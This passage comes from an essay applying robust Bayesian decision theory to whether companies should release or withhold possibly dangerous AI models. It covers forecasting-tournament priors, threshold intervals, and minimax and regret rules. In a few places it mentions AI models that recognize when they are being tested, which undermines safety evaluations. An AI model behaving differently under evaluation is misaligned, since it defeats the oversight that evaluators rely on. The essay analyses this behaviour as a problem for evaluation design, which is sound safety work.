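Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters, however, failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The correlations between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none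 was statistically significant. Excluding the least accurate participants would therefore do little to settle the dispute over extinction risk.

The experts did predict AI progress better than the superforecasters. They had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. The biggest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

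An evaluator could use these results to decide how far to trust each group. The four outcomes weren't independent, because faster general progress in AI raised all four scores. Treating them as a single outcome gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favor of the experts, while multiplying each group's probabilities as if the outcomes were independent gives about 65. Even the lower ratio is mainly evidence about which group better predicts what AI will be able to do. A superforecaster who underestimated progress could still be right that people will keep capable systems under control.

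Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can ever show who is good at estimating very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is equally good but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell them apart confidently under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, partly because their luck would differ. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a probability below 1%. The tournament had 172 questions on all subjects, which is too few to detect the difference, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice.

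### From the world to one system

Getting from a world-level prior to a system-level prior, p, takes several more assumptions, which the following example makes explicit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 2% |
| a | Share of W that comes from dangerous systems, rather than from people misusing safe ones | 50% |
| N | Number of comparable systems that companies build by 2050 | 100 |
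| s | Probability that a dangerous system gets through testing and into use | 20% |
| h | Probability that a dangerous system in use causes the catastrophe | 1% |

If the systems are independent and the risk from each is small, the world-level risk from dangerous systems is approximately the sum of the risks from each one:

a × W ≈ N × p × s × h

Solving for the system-level prior gives

p ≈ (a × W)/(N × s × h) = 0.01/0.2 = 5%

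Only W, the LEAP experts' median, comes from a survey. The other values are placeholders, and they matter as much as W does. Changing W from 2% to 1.5% or 10%, the ends of the set above, gives a system-level prior of 3.75% or 25%. Keeping W at 2% but assuming that tests let through only 2% of dangerous systems gives a prior of 50%. Better testing raises the prior because, with W held fixed, companies must be building dangerous systems more often.

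The value of h is probably the hardest to estimate, but it may not affect the decision much. Suppose h is 10% instead of 1%. The system-level prior falls from 5% to 0.5%, but a dangerous system in use is now ten times as likely to cause the catastrophe. If nearly all the harm from a miss comes from that catastrophe, the cost ratio rises from 50 to 500. The expected cost of releasing an untested system is 2.5 either way. Two evaluators can therefore disagree tenfold about p and still make the same decision, provided each uses their own h for both the prior and the cost ratio.

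Independence is a more questionable assumption, because companies train their systems in similar ways. In the extreme case, either all the systems are dangerous or none are. The catastrophe can then happen only if they all are, so p can't be lower than a × W, which is 1% here. With h at 10%, the system-level prior is about 1.2% if the danger is fully shared, compared with 0.5% if the systems are independent.

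A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact as if nobody would try to deflect the asteroid, but AI has no equally clear baseline without safety work, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them. This difficulty affects s in particular. Writing s separately doesn't solve it, but it shows what the evaluator has assumed about precautions.

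### The objection that the estimates have no basis

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the published estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only a few ways. One is to use similar past events, as insurers do with drivers' accidents, but there are no past events similar to extinction caused by AI. Another is to use a theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the tournament's forecasters mostly supported theirs with the same kind of speculation as everyone else.

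They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and an estimate made without a method isn't one. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

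Part of this argument is hard to answer, because a credal set built from surveys records what people believe, and its width doesn't show how much evidence they have. But the authors object only to using forecasts in public policy, and accept that they may help companies and other private decision-makers. A company that refuses to name a prior still implies a view about the probability of danger when it releases an untested model, because the release makes sense only if that probability is below the break-even point.

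One reader replied to the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the authors can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader added that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. The authors would give superforecasters more weight than AI experts, but the tournament's later results showed no overall difference in accuracy between the two groups, and the experts did better on AI progress.

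In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what the estimates are for. The usual way to hold forecasters to account is to set a deadline and wait, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone dies. He sees some promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe those and may learn something about larger ones.

Harford also argues that an accurate forecast can be useless for making a decision. His example is a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. World-level priors have the same limitation. Even if everyone knew that W was 2%, a company couldn't tell from that which of its models to withhold.

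## How far does the threshold move, and where do all credible priors agree?

Suppose evaluators disagree about the danger of one untested model as widely as forecasters disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. One evaluator gives the model a 0.38% chance of being dangerous, the median superforecaster's figure for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Another gives 3%, the median AI expert's figure in the same tournament, and a third gives 50%. The first two figures are world-level priors, borrowed only to give the dispute a realistic size. The table shows what they and several other figures would imply as system-level priors in the running example, where the cost ratio is 50.

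| Prior | Threshold | Cut-off score | Safe systems withheld | Dangerous systems released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 17 | 2.41 | 0.8% | 66% |
| 0.38% | 5.2 | 1.83 | 3% | 43% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.34 | 9% | 26% |
| 3% | 0.65 | 0.78 | 22% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 44% | 3% |
| 20% | 0.08 | −0.26 | 60% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.02 | −0.96 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 0.001 | −2.43 | 99% | below 0.001% |

The threshold is above 1 when the evaluator's prior is below the break-even probability of just under 2%, and the evaluator then releases the system unless the test gives evidence of danger. With a higher prior, the threshold falls below 1 and the evaluator withholds the system unless the test gives evidence of safety. An evaluator who starts at 0.38% should withhold only if the result is more than 5.2 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one. One who starts at 50% should withhold unless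 the result is at least 50 times as likely from a safe system. With the same test and the same losses from error, the first evaluator releases 43% of dangerous systems and the second withholds 83% of safe ones.

Taking logarithms of the threshold formula shows how the two quantities move together:

log(threshold) = −log(prior odds) − log(cost ratio)

The threshold moves one for one with the prior on this scale. If the prior odds are ten times higher, the threshold is ten times lower, whatever the starting prior. This is easy to miss when people state their priors as percentages. Raising the prior from 0.1% to 1% divides the threshold by about 10, as does raising it from 50% to 91%, but raising it from 40% to 50% divides the threshold by only 1.5. Two people who both call the danger very unlikely can therefore have thresholds further apart than two people who sound much more worried.

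### Threshold intervals

An evaluator with a credal set can calculate the threshold for every prior in it. The range of these thresholds is the threshold interval, which runs from 0.02 to 5.2 for priors from 50% down to 0.38%. A likelihood ratio above 5.2 favors withholding the system under every prior in the set, and one below 0.02 favors release under every prior. Likelihood ratios outside the interval form the prior-insensitive region. Inside the interval, the decision depends on which prior the evaluator uses.

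People can agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 20. The posterior is then 7% for someone who started at 0.38% and 95% for someone who started at 50%, but both are above the break-even probability, so both people withhold the system. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017), a paper on measuring how much statistical results depend on assumptions such as the prior, similarly counts a model as robust even when the prior changes the answer substantially, provided the change is too small to affect any decision based on it.

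The width of the interval, measured as its top divided by its bottom, has a simple formula:

width = highest prior odds ÷ lowest prior odds

The width is about 260 for priors of 0.38% to 50% and about 8 for priors of 0.38% to 3%. It is about 9 for the system-level priors of 3.75% to 25% that were converted earlier from world-level forecasts. The cost ratio doesn't affect the width because it appears in both ends of the interval and cancels. For priors of 0.38% to 50%, raising the cost ratio from 50 to 500 moves the interval down to between 0.002 and 0.52, and lowering it to 5 moves the interval up to between 0.2 and 52. So a committee can't narrow a dispute over priors by changing the cost ratio.

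Raising the cost ratio can move the disagreement to likelihood ratios where it does less harm. An untested system has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is within the range of disagreement at a cost ratio of 50. At any cost ratio above about 262, even the evaluator with a prior of 0.38% would withhold an untested system, so all the evaluators agree. The same is true if they have run a test but can learn nothing from it, as with the coding assistant that can recognize tests. At a cost ratio of 50, evaluators with priors from 3% to 50% would all withhold such a system, because their priors are above the break-even probability, but the evaluator at 0.38% would not.

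### The prior at which the decision changes

The calculation also works in reverse. For a given test result with likelihood ratio L, the evaluator can find the prior at which the two acts have equal expected cost:

switching prior = 1/(1 + R × L)

In the running example, a score of 0.5 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.37, and the switching prior is 5.2%. People with lower priors should release the system, and people with higher priors should withhold it. A committee that disagrees about whether the prior is 10% or 40% doesn't need to resolve that disagreement here, because both priors are high enough to withhold the system.

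*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012) uses the same idea to check whether two automatic classifiers are equivalent. Each classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes by comparing the log odds with a fixed threshold. In one example, changing the prior anywhere from 68.4% to just below 97% doesn't change how any possible case is classified. The evidence can occur in only a limited number of combinations, so changing the prior makes no difference until it moves the threshold past the likelihood ratio of one of them.

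Safety benchmarks also have a limited number of possible results. Kaur's 520-prompt benchmark gave a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for no harmful answers and 1.54 for one, and the ratio roughly doubles with each further harmful answer. At a cost ratio of 50, everyone with a prior above 2.5% should withhold the model whatever the result, so evaluators with priors of 3% and 50% should both withhold it. An evaluator with a prior of 0.38% should release the model after two harmful answers and withhold it after three. If the credal set includes that prior, all the priors lead to the same decision only when a model gives at least three harmful answers. Fewer than 2% of models do, whether dangerous or not, so for nearly every model the decision depends on the prior.

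### How often the prior decides

The two bell curves of the running example allow a more general calculation. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2013) gives the error rates for two such curves at any threshold. Subtracting the rates at the two ends of the interval gives the share of systems in between.

Evaluators with priors from 0.38% to 50% disagree about whether to release systems that score between −0.96 and 1.83. About 80% of safe systems and 43% of dangerous ones score in this range. All the evaluators would release the 17% of safe systems that score below it, and all would withhold the 57% of dangerous systems and 3% of safe ones that score above it. They therefore agree on the right decision more often for dangerous systems than for safe ones. The share of all systems expected to fall in the disputed range also depends on the prior. An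 evaluator with a 0.38% prior expects about 80%, while one with a 50% prior expects 61% because they think more of the systems are dangerous.

A better test changes this a lot. The next table varies the distance between the two curves' means, which is 2 in the running example, and keeps the cost ratio at 50.

| Distance between means | Priors 0.38%–50%: safe systems in dispute | Priors 0.38%–50%: dangerous systems in dispute | Priors 0.38%–3%: safe systems in dispute | Priors 0.38%–3%: dangerous systems in dispute |
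|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 88% | 46% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 43% | 18% | 32% |
| 3 | 40% | 17% | 7% | 12% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 2% | 4% |

With the means 4 apart, the zone contains only 15% of safe systems and 5% of dangerous ones. People disagree as much as before, so the threshold on the likelihood ratio still ranges from 0.02 to 5.2. But each extra point of score now changes the likelihood ratio by more, so that range covers 1.4 points instead of 2.8. It also lies between the peaks of the two curves, where few systems of either kind score.

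Improving the test from 2 to 4 reduces the disputed cases among safe systems more than convincing everyone above 3% that they are wrong would. With the original test, narrowing the priors to 0.38%–3% still leaves 18% of safe systems and 32% of dangerous ones in dispute. Improving the test may also be more realistic, since participants in the 2022 tournament barely changed their views after months of discussion.

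One way to get a distance of 4 is to run four independent tests of the original quality and average the scores, which leaves the means unchanged and halves the standard deviation. *Asymptotic global robustness in bayesian decision theory* starts from the general version of this result, that new observations can make a decision less sensitive to both the prior and the loss function. But the four tests must be independent, and they aren't if a dangerous model can recognize all of them as tests.

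These figures assume that the evaluator knows the likelihood ratio exactly. At a score of −1.2 it is 0.012, which is low enough for everyone to release the system. If the true ratio could be up to three times higher or lower, it might be as high as 0.037, which is inside the disputed interval, so they would no longer all agree to release it. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Under Interval Uncertainty*, Kreinovich, Nguyen and Niwitpong deal with a similar case, in which a measurement is known only to within some margin of error. They call the decision easy if the whole range of possible values lies on one side of the threshold. Otherwise, they suggest that the decision-maker may hold off, though they accept that there is sometimes no time to wait.

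### Are disputed cases really harder?

Experiments with automatic classifiers suggest that even a sensible prior would not get most cases in the disputed zone right, and that the zone is not just an artifact of including too many opinions. A credal classifier applies many priors and names a single class only when they all lead to it. Researchers can compare how accurate an ordinary classifier, which uses one prior, is on the cases where the credal classifier named a single class and on the cases where it did not.

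*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) reports this comparison over a collection of data sets. One ordinary classifier, which its designers considered fairly robust to the choice of prior, was right in 82% of the cases where the priors agreed and only 47% of the cases where they didn't. In *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014), the researchers built one credal set from expert opinion. An ordinary classifier whose prior was in that set was right about 60% of the time on the cases where the priors disagreed.

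So disagreement among priors can be a useful warning that a confident answer is unreliable. But the warning depends on which credal set is used, because a case disputed under one set could be undisputed under another. The researchers also had a large number of past cases with known answers, which AI evaluators mostly lack, so nobody can yet say how often a single prior would be wrong about dangerous AI systems in the disputed zone.

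### What an evaluator may do inside the zone

In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, the statistician James Berger describes the field as the study of how much Bayesian answers depend on uncertain inputs. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes his view that an answer is good only if any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data would give approximately the same one. One reason for this requirement is that nobody can state a prior with perfect precision. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) cites Berger on this point and describes the usual "global" check, calculating the lowest and highest answers over a set of priors. A threshold interval gives the lowest and highest thresholds over such a set.

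Peter Walley's theory leads to almost the same calculations but interprets the set of priors differently. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, explains that Berger's approach requires each prior to be reasonable by itself, while Walley's requires this only of the set as a whole. Berger's approach is a better fit for a credal set assembled from forecasters, because every number in it is somebody's opinion. Walley's suits an evaluator who has no opinion more definite than the range. If the result falls in the disputed zone, an evaluator using forecasters' priors can hope to settle the matter by finding out which forecaster is right, but one who has only a range may have nothing more to find out.

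Neither approach picks one act inside the zone. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main rules for deciding which acts remain permissible. Under E-admissibility, an act is permissible if it is best under at least one prior in the set. Under maximality, an act is permissible unless some single alternative is better under every prior. When the only two acts are release and withholding, both rules permit either act inside the zone and only one outside it. Both rules also have the attractive property that fewer acts remain permissible as the credal set shrinks.

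The rules can give different results if the company has a third option. Suppose it could release the model to a few vetted customers, with a loss of 0.6 if the model is safe and 25 if it is dangerous. For any single probability of danger, either full release or withholding has a lower expected loss, so E-admissibility rules out the limited release. But maximality allows it if the credible posteriors run from below 1.5% to above 2.4%, because neither alternative is better across that whole range. Full release is worse than limited release at the high end, and withholding is worse at the low end.

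Troffaes makes a good case against allowing the middle option, using a similar example with bets on a coin. In that example, choosing at random between two other bets, in the right proportions, is better than the middle bet under every prior. Likewise, the company could release the model with 45% probability and otherwise withhold it. The expected loss would be 0.55 if the model is safe and 22.5 if it is dangerous, both lower than for the limited release. Few companies would want to decide by lottery, but the comparison shows that a compromise isn't reasonable just because people disagree. If the limited release's losses were instead 0.4 and 20, respectively, it would be the best act for anyone whose posterior is between 1.3% and 2.9%, and both rules would allow it.

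The evaluator can also postpone the decision and run another test. In the running example, the score of 0.5 is well inside the zone. A second, independent test of the same quality would move the combined evidence out of the zone about 33% of the time if the system is safe and 38% of the time if it is dangerous. Those are useful odds if the test takes a week, but postponing favors the people who want to withhold the model, because the company withholds it in the meantime.

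### The objection that this is no guidance

One objection to maximality is that when it permits two acts, it gives the evaluator no guidance on which to choose. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends maximality against this objection, using a pause in AI development as an example. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might mainly hold back the most careful companies. Someone weighing these arguments might put the probability that a pause reduces existential risk between 45% and 65% and be unable to narrow it further. Maximality then permits supporting the pause, opposing it or ignoring it.

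*A Note Against the Maximality Rule* (2026) objects that the rule discards information here. Most of the interval lies above 50%, so it leans toward the pause being helpful, but the rule gives the same result as it would for someone who considers both outcomes equally likely, because only the two ends of the interval matter. The essay was an entry in an online competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's work on such problems. The competition received 76 essays, according to Aldred and Tremlett (2026) in *Results*.

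*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, by Magnus Vinding, argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, so an arbitrary choice of boundary can determine whether an extreme one is included in the set of credible priors. In the running example, replacing 0.38% with 0.12% as the lowest credible prior raises the top of the threshold interval from 5.2 to 17. For 23% of dangerous systems, this turns a unanimous decision to withhold into a disputed one. Both priors are medians of groups of skeptical forecasters, and it would be hard to defend admitting one but not the other.

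DiGiovanni replies that people who can't rank two acts by their total consequences can still choose between them for other reasons, such as a moral rule against certain kinds of harm. Picking an arbitrary number and using it to maximize expected value would only hide that the evidence doesn't settle which number to use. DiGiovanni also notes that the rule is less permissive about ordinary choices, since no plausible prior favors wandering blindly into the road over walking on the sidewalk.

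The reply works better for an individual's beliefs than for a company's release decision. A company may have other reasons to act, such as a promise in its published safety policy not to release a model until it passes certain tests. Without such reasons, it will still either release the model or withhold it, and telling the committee that both are permissible gives the losing side no reason to accept the result.

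After the score of 0.5, the evaluator can also tell the committee that release makes sense only for people whose prior is below 5.2%. This switching prior changes with every new piece of evidence, even when the result stays inside the zone, which answers part of the objection about lost information. It also doesn't depend on where anyone drew the boundary of the credal set. The members only have to agree on whether the prior is above or below 5.2%. If they can't, they need a further rule for choosing a single threshold.

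## Which single threshold should be used if the prior cannot be settled?

A committee that can't agree whether the prior is above or below 5.2% may still agree on a rule for choosing a cut-off, as long as the rule doesn't require settling the prior. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the main rules of this kind as ways to find an act that works "uniformly well" over all possible states of the world. No cut-off is best under every prior, so the rules are based on different definitions of working well.

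### A curve, a line and the gap between them

If the evaluator knows the prior and uses the best cut-off for it, the expected loss is the Bayes risk, the lowest anyone could achieve with that test. In the running example, the Bayes risk is 0.12 at a prior of 0.38% and 0.56 at 10%, peaks at 0.60 near 20%, and falls to 0.45 at 50%. It is zero at priors of 0% and 100%, because an evaluator who is certain, and right, makes no mistakes. Plotted against the prior, the Bayes risk is concave, meaning that the curve bends downward everywhere.

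If the evaluator keeps one cut-off whatever the prior is, the error rates stay the same, so the expected loss changes linearly with the prior. For example, the line for the cut-off designed for a prior of 0.38% rises from 0.03, if no system is dangerous, to 21.6, if all of them are. This line touches the curve showing the lowest achievable expected loss at each prior when the prior is 0.38%, and lies above it everywhere else. The vertical gap between them is the regret, the extra expected loss from designing the cut-off for the wrong prior.

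Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, give a formula for this gap. One of their examples is a referee who can't remember how often each player commits fouls and so sorts the players into a few types. Write α(q) for the share of safe systems withheld under the cut-off designed for prior q, and β(q) for the share of dangerous systems released. If the right prior is p, then

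regret = (1 − p)[α(q) − α(p)] + pR[β(q) − β(p)]

The first term is the change in expected loss from false alarms, and the second is the change from misses. The right prior is the one that matches the real share of dangerous systems among those the evaluator can't tell apart before testing. If the evaluator designs for 0.38% and the right prior is 50%, the loss from false alarms falls by 0.40 but the loss from misses rises by 10.76, so the regret is about 10.4. The opposite mistake adds 0.79 to the loss from false alarms and takes 0.08 off the loss from misses, for a regret of 0.71.

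For any fixed cut-off, the largest regret over a credal interval is at one of its two ends, as Varshney and Varshney prove in their later paper on group minimax testing. Regret is the expected loss from using that cut-off minus the lowest achievable expected loss. Plotted against the prior, the first is a straight line and the second is a concave curve, so their difference is convex and can't peak between the ends. The evaluator therefore only has to check the lowest and highest credible priors.

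The same paper shows how to minimise the largest regret. The method is to draw a straight line between the two points on the hill-shaped curve above the ends of the interval, then choose the cut-off whose own line has the same slope. The regret is then equal at both ends. Any other cut-off would lower the regret at one end but raise it at the other.

### Three rules and what they recommend

Minimax chooses the cut-off whose largest expected loss, over every prior from 0 to 1, is smallest. Gamma-minimax considers only the priors in the credal set. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that gamma-minimax reduces to the ordinary Bayesian rule when the set contains one prior and to minimax when it contains all of them. Minimax regret chooses the cut-off whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*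 (2026) applies minimax regret to climate policy. It calculates each policy's regret under 100 different states of the world and picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

The next table applies the rules to the running example, with a credal set from 0.38% to 50%.

| How the cut-off is chosen | Cut-off | Acts as if the prior were | Safe systems withheld | Dangerous systems released | Regret if 0.38% is right | Regret if 50% is right |
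|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.38% | 1.83 | 0.38% | 3% | 43% | 0 | 10.4 |
| Designed for 50% | −0.96 | 50% | 83% | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0 |
| Minimax and Gamma-minimax | −0.26 | 20% | 60% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Minimax regret | 0.01 | 12.6% | 49% | 2% | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Minimax selects the cut-off whose line touches the top of the hill. That line is flat, so the expected loss is 0.60 whatever the prior. Gamma-minimax gives the same cut-off because the top of the hill is inside the credal set. Minimax regret gives a higher expected loss than minimax if the prior is 50% (0.84), but a lower one if it is 0.38% (0.50).

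According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, which is minimax stated in terms of benefits instead of costs, but the two agree only in special cases. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) works out when they agree for automatic classifiers. If every prior from 0 to 1 is allowed, they agree when a correct decision costs the same in both states. If the priors are restricted to an interval, they agree when the Bayes risk is equal at both ends. The line between the two end points is then flat, so the parallel line that touches the hill does so at its top. In the running example, this would happen with a credal set from 0.38% to about 88%, and both rules would act as if the prior were 20%.

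The 12.6% in the table comes from the minimax regret calculation and depends on the test, so it isn't anyone's estimate of the danger. With a better test, whose two means are 4 apart instead of 2, minimax regret over the same credal set is equivalent to using a prior of 15.6%. The committee shouldn't quote the 12.6% as a compromise forecast or use it in other decisions.

### How much the end points matter

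Because only the two ends count, the rule can be criticized for replacing one disputed number with two. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make this criticism about investment planning. They show that when a planner has n quantities to set, at most n + 1 of the listed scenarios determine the answer. A cut-off is a single quantity, so at most two priors determine it. They conclude that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

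Recomputing the example with other end points shows how serious this is.

| Credal set | Minimax-regret cut-off | Acts as if the prior were | Largest regret | Gamma-minimax acts as if the prior were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12%–50% | 0.05 | 11.7% | 0.43 | 20% |
| 0.38%–50% | 0.01 | 12.6% | 0.38 | 20% |
| 3%–50% | −0.18 | 17.5% | 0.20 | 20% |
| 0.38%–95% | −0.29 | 21% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 3.75%–25% | 0.06 | 11.5% | 0.09 | 20% |
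| 0.38%–12% | 0.62 | 4.1% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.38%–3% | 1.17 | 1.4% | 0.04 | 3% |

The lowest prior in the set has little influence on the minimax-regret cut-off. Replacing 0.38% with 0.12% more than tripled the top of the threshold interval, but it moves this cut-off only from 0.01 to 0.05. Even if the set extends down to zero, minimax regret gives the same cut-off as a prior of 11.2%. The regret from withholding a system unnecessarily can never exceed 1, and at a prior of 0.38% nearly all the systems are already safe, so adding a more extreme skeptic barely raises the possible regret. The committee therefore doesn't need to decide whether to include someone like Thorstad, who gave 0.00002%.

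The as-if prior depends heavily on the highest prior in the set. Lowering that highest prior from 50% to 12% cuts the as-if prior to a third, and lowering it to 3% cuts the as-if prior to a ninth. Gamma-minimax depends on the highest prior even more directly when the whole set lies below 20%, because it then uses the highest credible prior as its estimate. A committee using either rule should therefore focus its debate on the highest prior it is willing to accept as credible, although this dependence also gives worried members a reason to exaggerate.

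Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) suggests a way to include extreme priors without counting them fully. Each probability in the set gets a weight for how seriously to take it, and the rule compares weighted regrets. If the weights in the example fall steadily from 1 at a prior of 0.38% to 0.5 at 50%, the cut-off rises from 0.01 to 0.19, and the as-if prior drops to 9.2%. This answers Vinding's objection to drawing a sharp boundary around the credible priors. But the committee still has to agree on the weights, and people who couldn't agree on a prior may not find that any easier.

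### Too pessimistic?

Critics often call minimax pessimistic. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a direct-marketing campaign. The worst case is that nobody wants the product, so a company that minimizes its largest loss may plan as if it had no potential customers.

Minimax looks sensible in the running example only because correct decisions there cause no loss. Suppose instead, as in the earlier example, that a dangerous model does harm worth 20 even if it stays inside the company, and that releasing it still means a loss of 50. The worst case is now that every system is dangerous, whatever the cut-off, so minimax over all priors withholds every system whatever its test result. Gamma-minimax with the 0.38%–50% set uses the 50% prior and withholds 76% of safe systems. Minimax regret subtracts the 20, since no decision could have prevented it, and withholds 41% of safe systems.

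The same problem arises in other fields. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) replaces loss with regret because rules based on worst-case loss are sensitive to a constant term that the decision doesn't affect. Anderson and Zachary describe a disaster scenario in which every option does badly. Minimax would choose whichever option is slightly less bad in the disaster, even if it is much worse in every other scenario. They also simulated a choice among three options with two equally likely scenarios and all costs drawn at random. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax and 0.329 under minimax regret, about 4% lower.

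*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* includes AI among the subjects where people may be unable to assign probabilities at all, and says that eliminating the worst-case scenario is tempting in such cases. In the example, the company would have to withhold every system to do this, and the skeptics would have good reason to object.

The skeptics can object to minimax regret too. If they are right, its expected cost is 0.50 per system, more than four times the minimum of 0.12. If 50% is right, its expected cost is less than twice the minimum. The skeptics might propose measuring regret as a ratio instead of a difference. Equalizing the ratios gives a cut-off of 0.36, as if the prior were 6.7%, and an expected cost of about 3.2 times the minimum whichever side is right. Differences seem the better measure when everyone accepts the same cost ratio, because avoiding a loss of 0.1 is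 worth just as much whoever is right. But the committee still has to choose between the two measures, and using ratios roughly halves the as-if prior.

Another way to limit pessimism is to use a best-guess prior but cap the loss if that prior is wrong. Statisticians call this the restricted Bayes or Hodges–Lehmann rule. Bayram and Gezici adapt it to signal detection in *On the Restricted Neyman-Pearson Approach for Composite Hypothesis-Testing*. They argue that a purely Bayesian rule can perform very badly if the estimated prior is wrong, while a worst-case rule ignores the information in the estimate.

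Suppose the committee's best guess is that 1% of systems are dangerous, but it refuses to release more than 4% of the dangerous ones. The best cut-off for a prior of 1% is 1.34, which would release 26% of dangerous systems. The cap lowers the cut-off to 0.25, which withholds 40% of safe systems. If 1% is right, the expected loss rises from 0.22 to 0.42. The cap sets this same cut-off for every member whose best guess is below 8.2%, which makes it attractive to a divided committee. Members with higher guesses would want a stricter cut-off even without the cap. A committee may well find it easier to agree on the largest share of dangerous systems it could defend releasing than on how common such systems are.

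### Options that nobody chooses

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because adding an option can change the decision even if nobody takes the new option. Regret compares each option with the best one available, so a new option can increase the regret of the others.

For example, suppose the credible posteriors after a test run from 0.5% to 4%. Releasing the model has its largest regret, 1.04, at 4%. Withholding it has its largest regret, 0.75, at 0.5%, so the company should withhold. Now suppose the company could also publish the model's weights, the numbers that would let anyone run it. If the model is safe, publication brings an extra benefit of 1 compared with ordinary release. If the model is dangerous, publication causes a loss of 120. Publication has a largest regret of 2.88, so it is the worst of the three options. But at 0.5% it has the lowest expected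 loss, which raises the regret of withholding to 1.39. The largest regret of ordinary release is still 1.04, so the company should now release the model.

Anderson and Zachary warn that this could let firms competing for public contracts manipulate the rule by submitting a proposal just to change how the others compare. People inside an AI company could do the same by adding an extreme option to the list. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that adding an option never changes the order of the others under maxmin expected utility, which is Gamma-minimax in terms of benefits. A committee that worries more about manipulation than about pessimism has a reason to prefer Gamma-minimax.

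Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, views this behavior more favorably, as the sign that a decision-maker perceives ambiguity. According to Anderson and Zachary, under one of Stoye's axioms for minimax regret, a new option can't change the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good. Publication could change the choice because it was the best option if the model was safe. The committee can protect itself by listing the options before the test and including only those it would seriously consider.

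No rule avoids every objection like this. Chernoff listed the properties an objective rule should have and found that no rule satisfied them all when there were finitely many states. After he dropped one property, the only rule left was to treat all states as equally likely. With the two states "safe" and "dangerous", that rule sets the prior probability of danger at 50%, but dividing "dangerous" into two kinds raises it to 67%. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) likewise lists eight desirable properties and shows that none of the commonly used criteria satisfies all eight, but that a repeated form of minimax regret satisfies them under certain conditions.

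### When the plan looks wrong afterward

So far the evaluator has chosen a cut-off before seeing the score. Deciding after seeing the score would make no difference with a single prior, but it can make a large difference with a credal set.

Suppose a system scores −0.3. This is below the minimax-regret cut-off of 0.01, so the plan is to release it. But the decision changes if the evaluator updates every prior in the set on that score and then applies minimax regret again. The posteriors run from 0.03% to 6.9%. Releasing the system has a regret of 2.5 at the top of that range, and withholding it has a regret of 0.99 at the bottom, so the evaluator should withhold it. Repeating this for every score gives an after-the-fact cut-off of −0.60. The two cut-offs give different decisions for 23% of safe systems and 2% of dangerous ones.

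The versions differ because one is applied before the test and the other after the score is known. Before the test, the evaluator adds up the regret over all possible scores, under one prior at a time. Only about 1% of dangerous systems score −0.3 or lower, so mistakes there add little to the total. Once the score is known, its rarity no longer matters. The evaluator compares the two acts at that score alone, each under the posterior that is worst for it.

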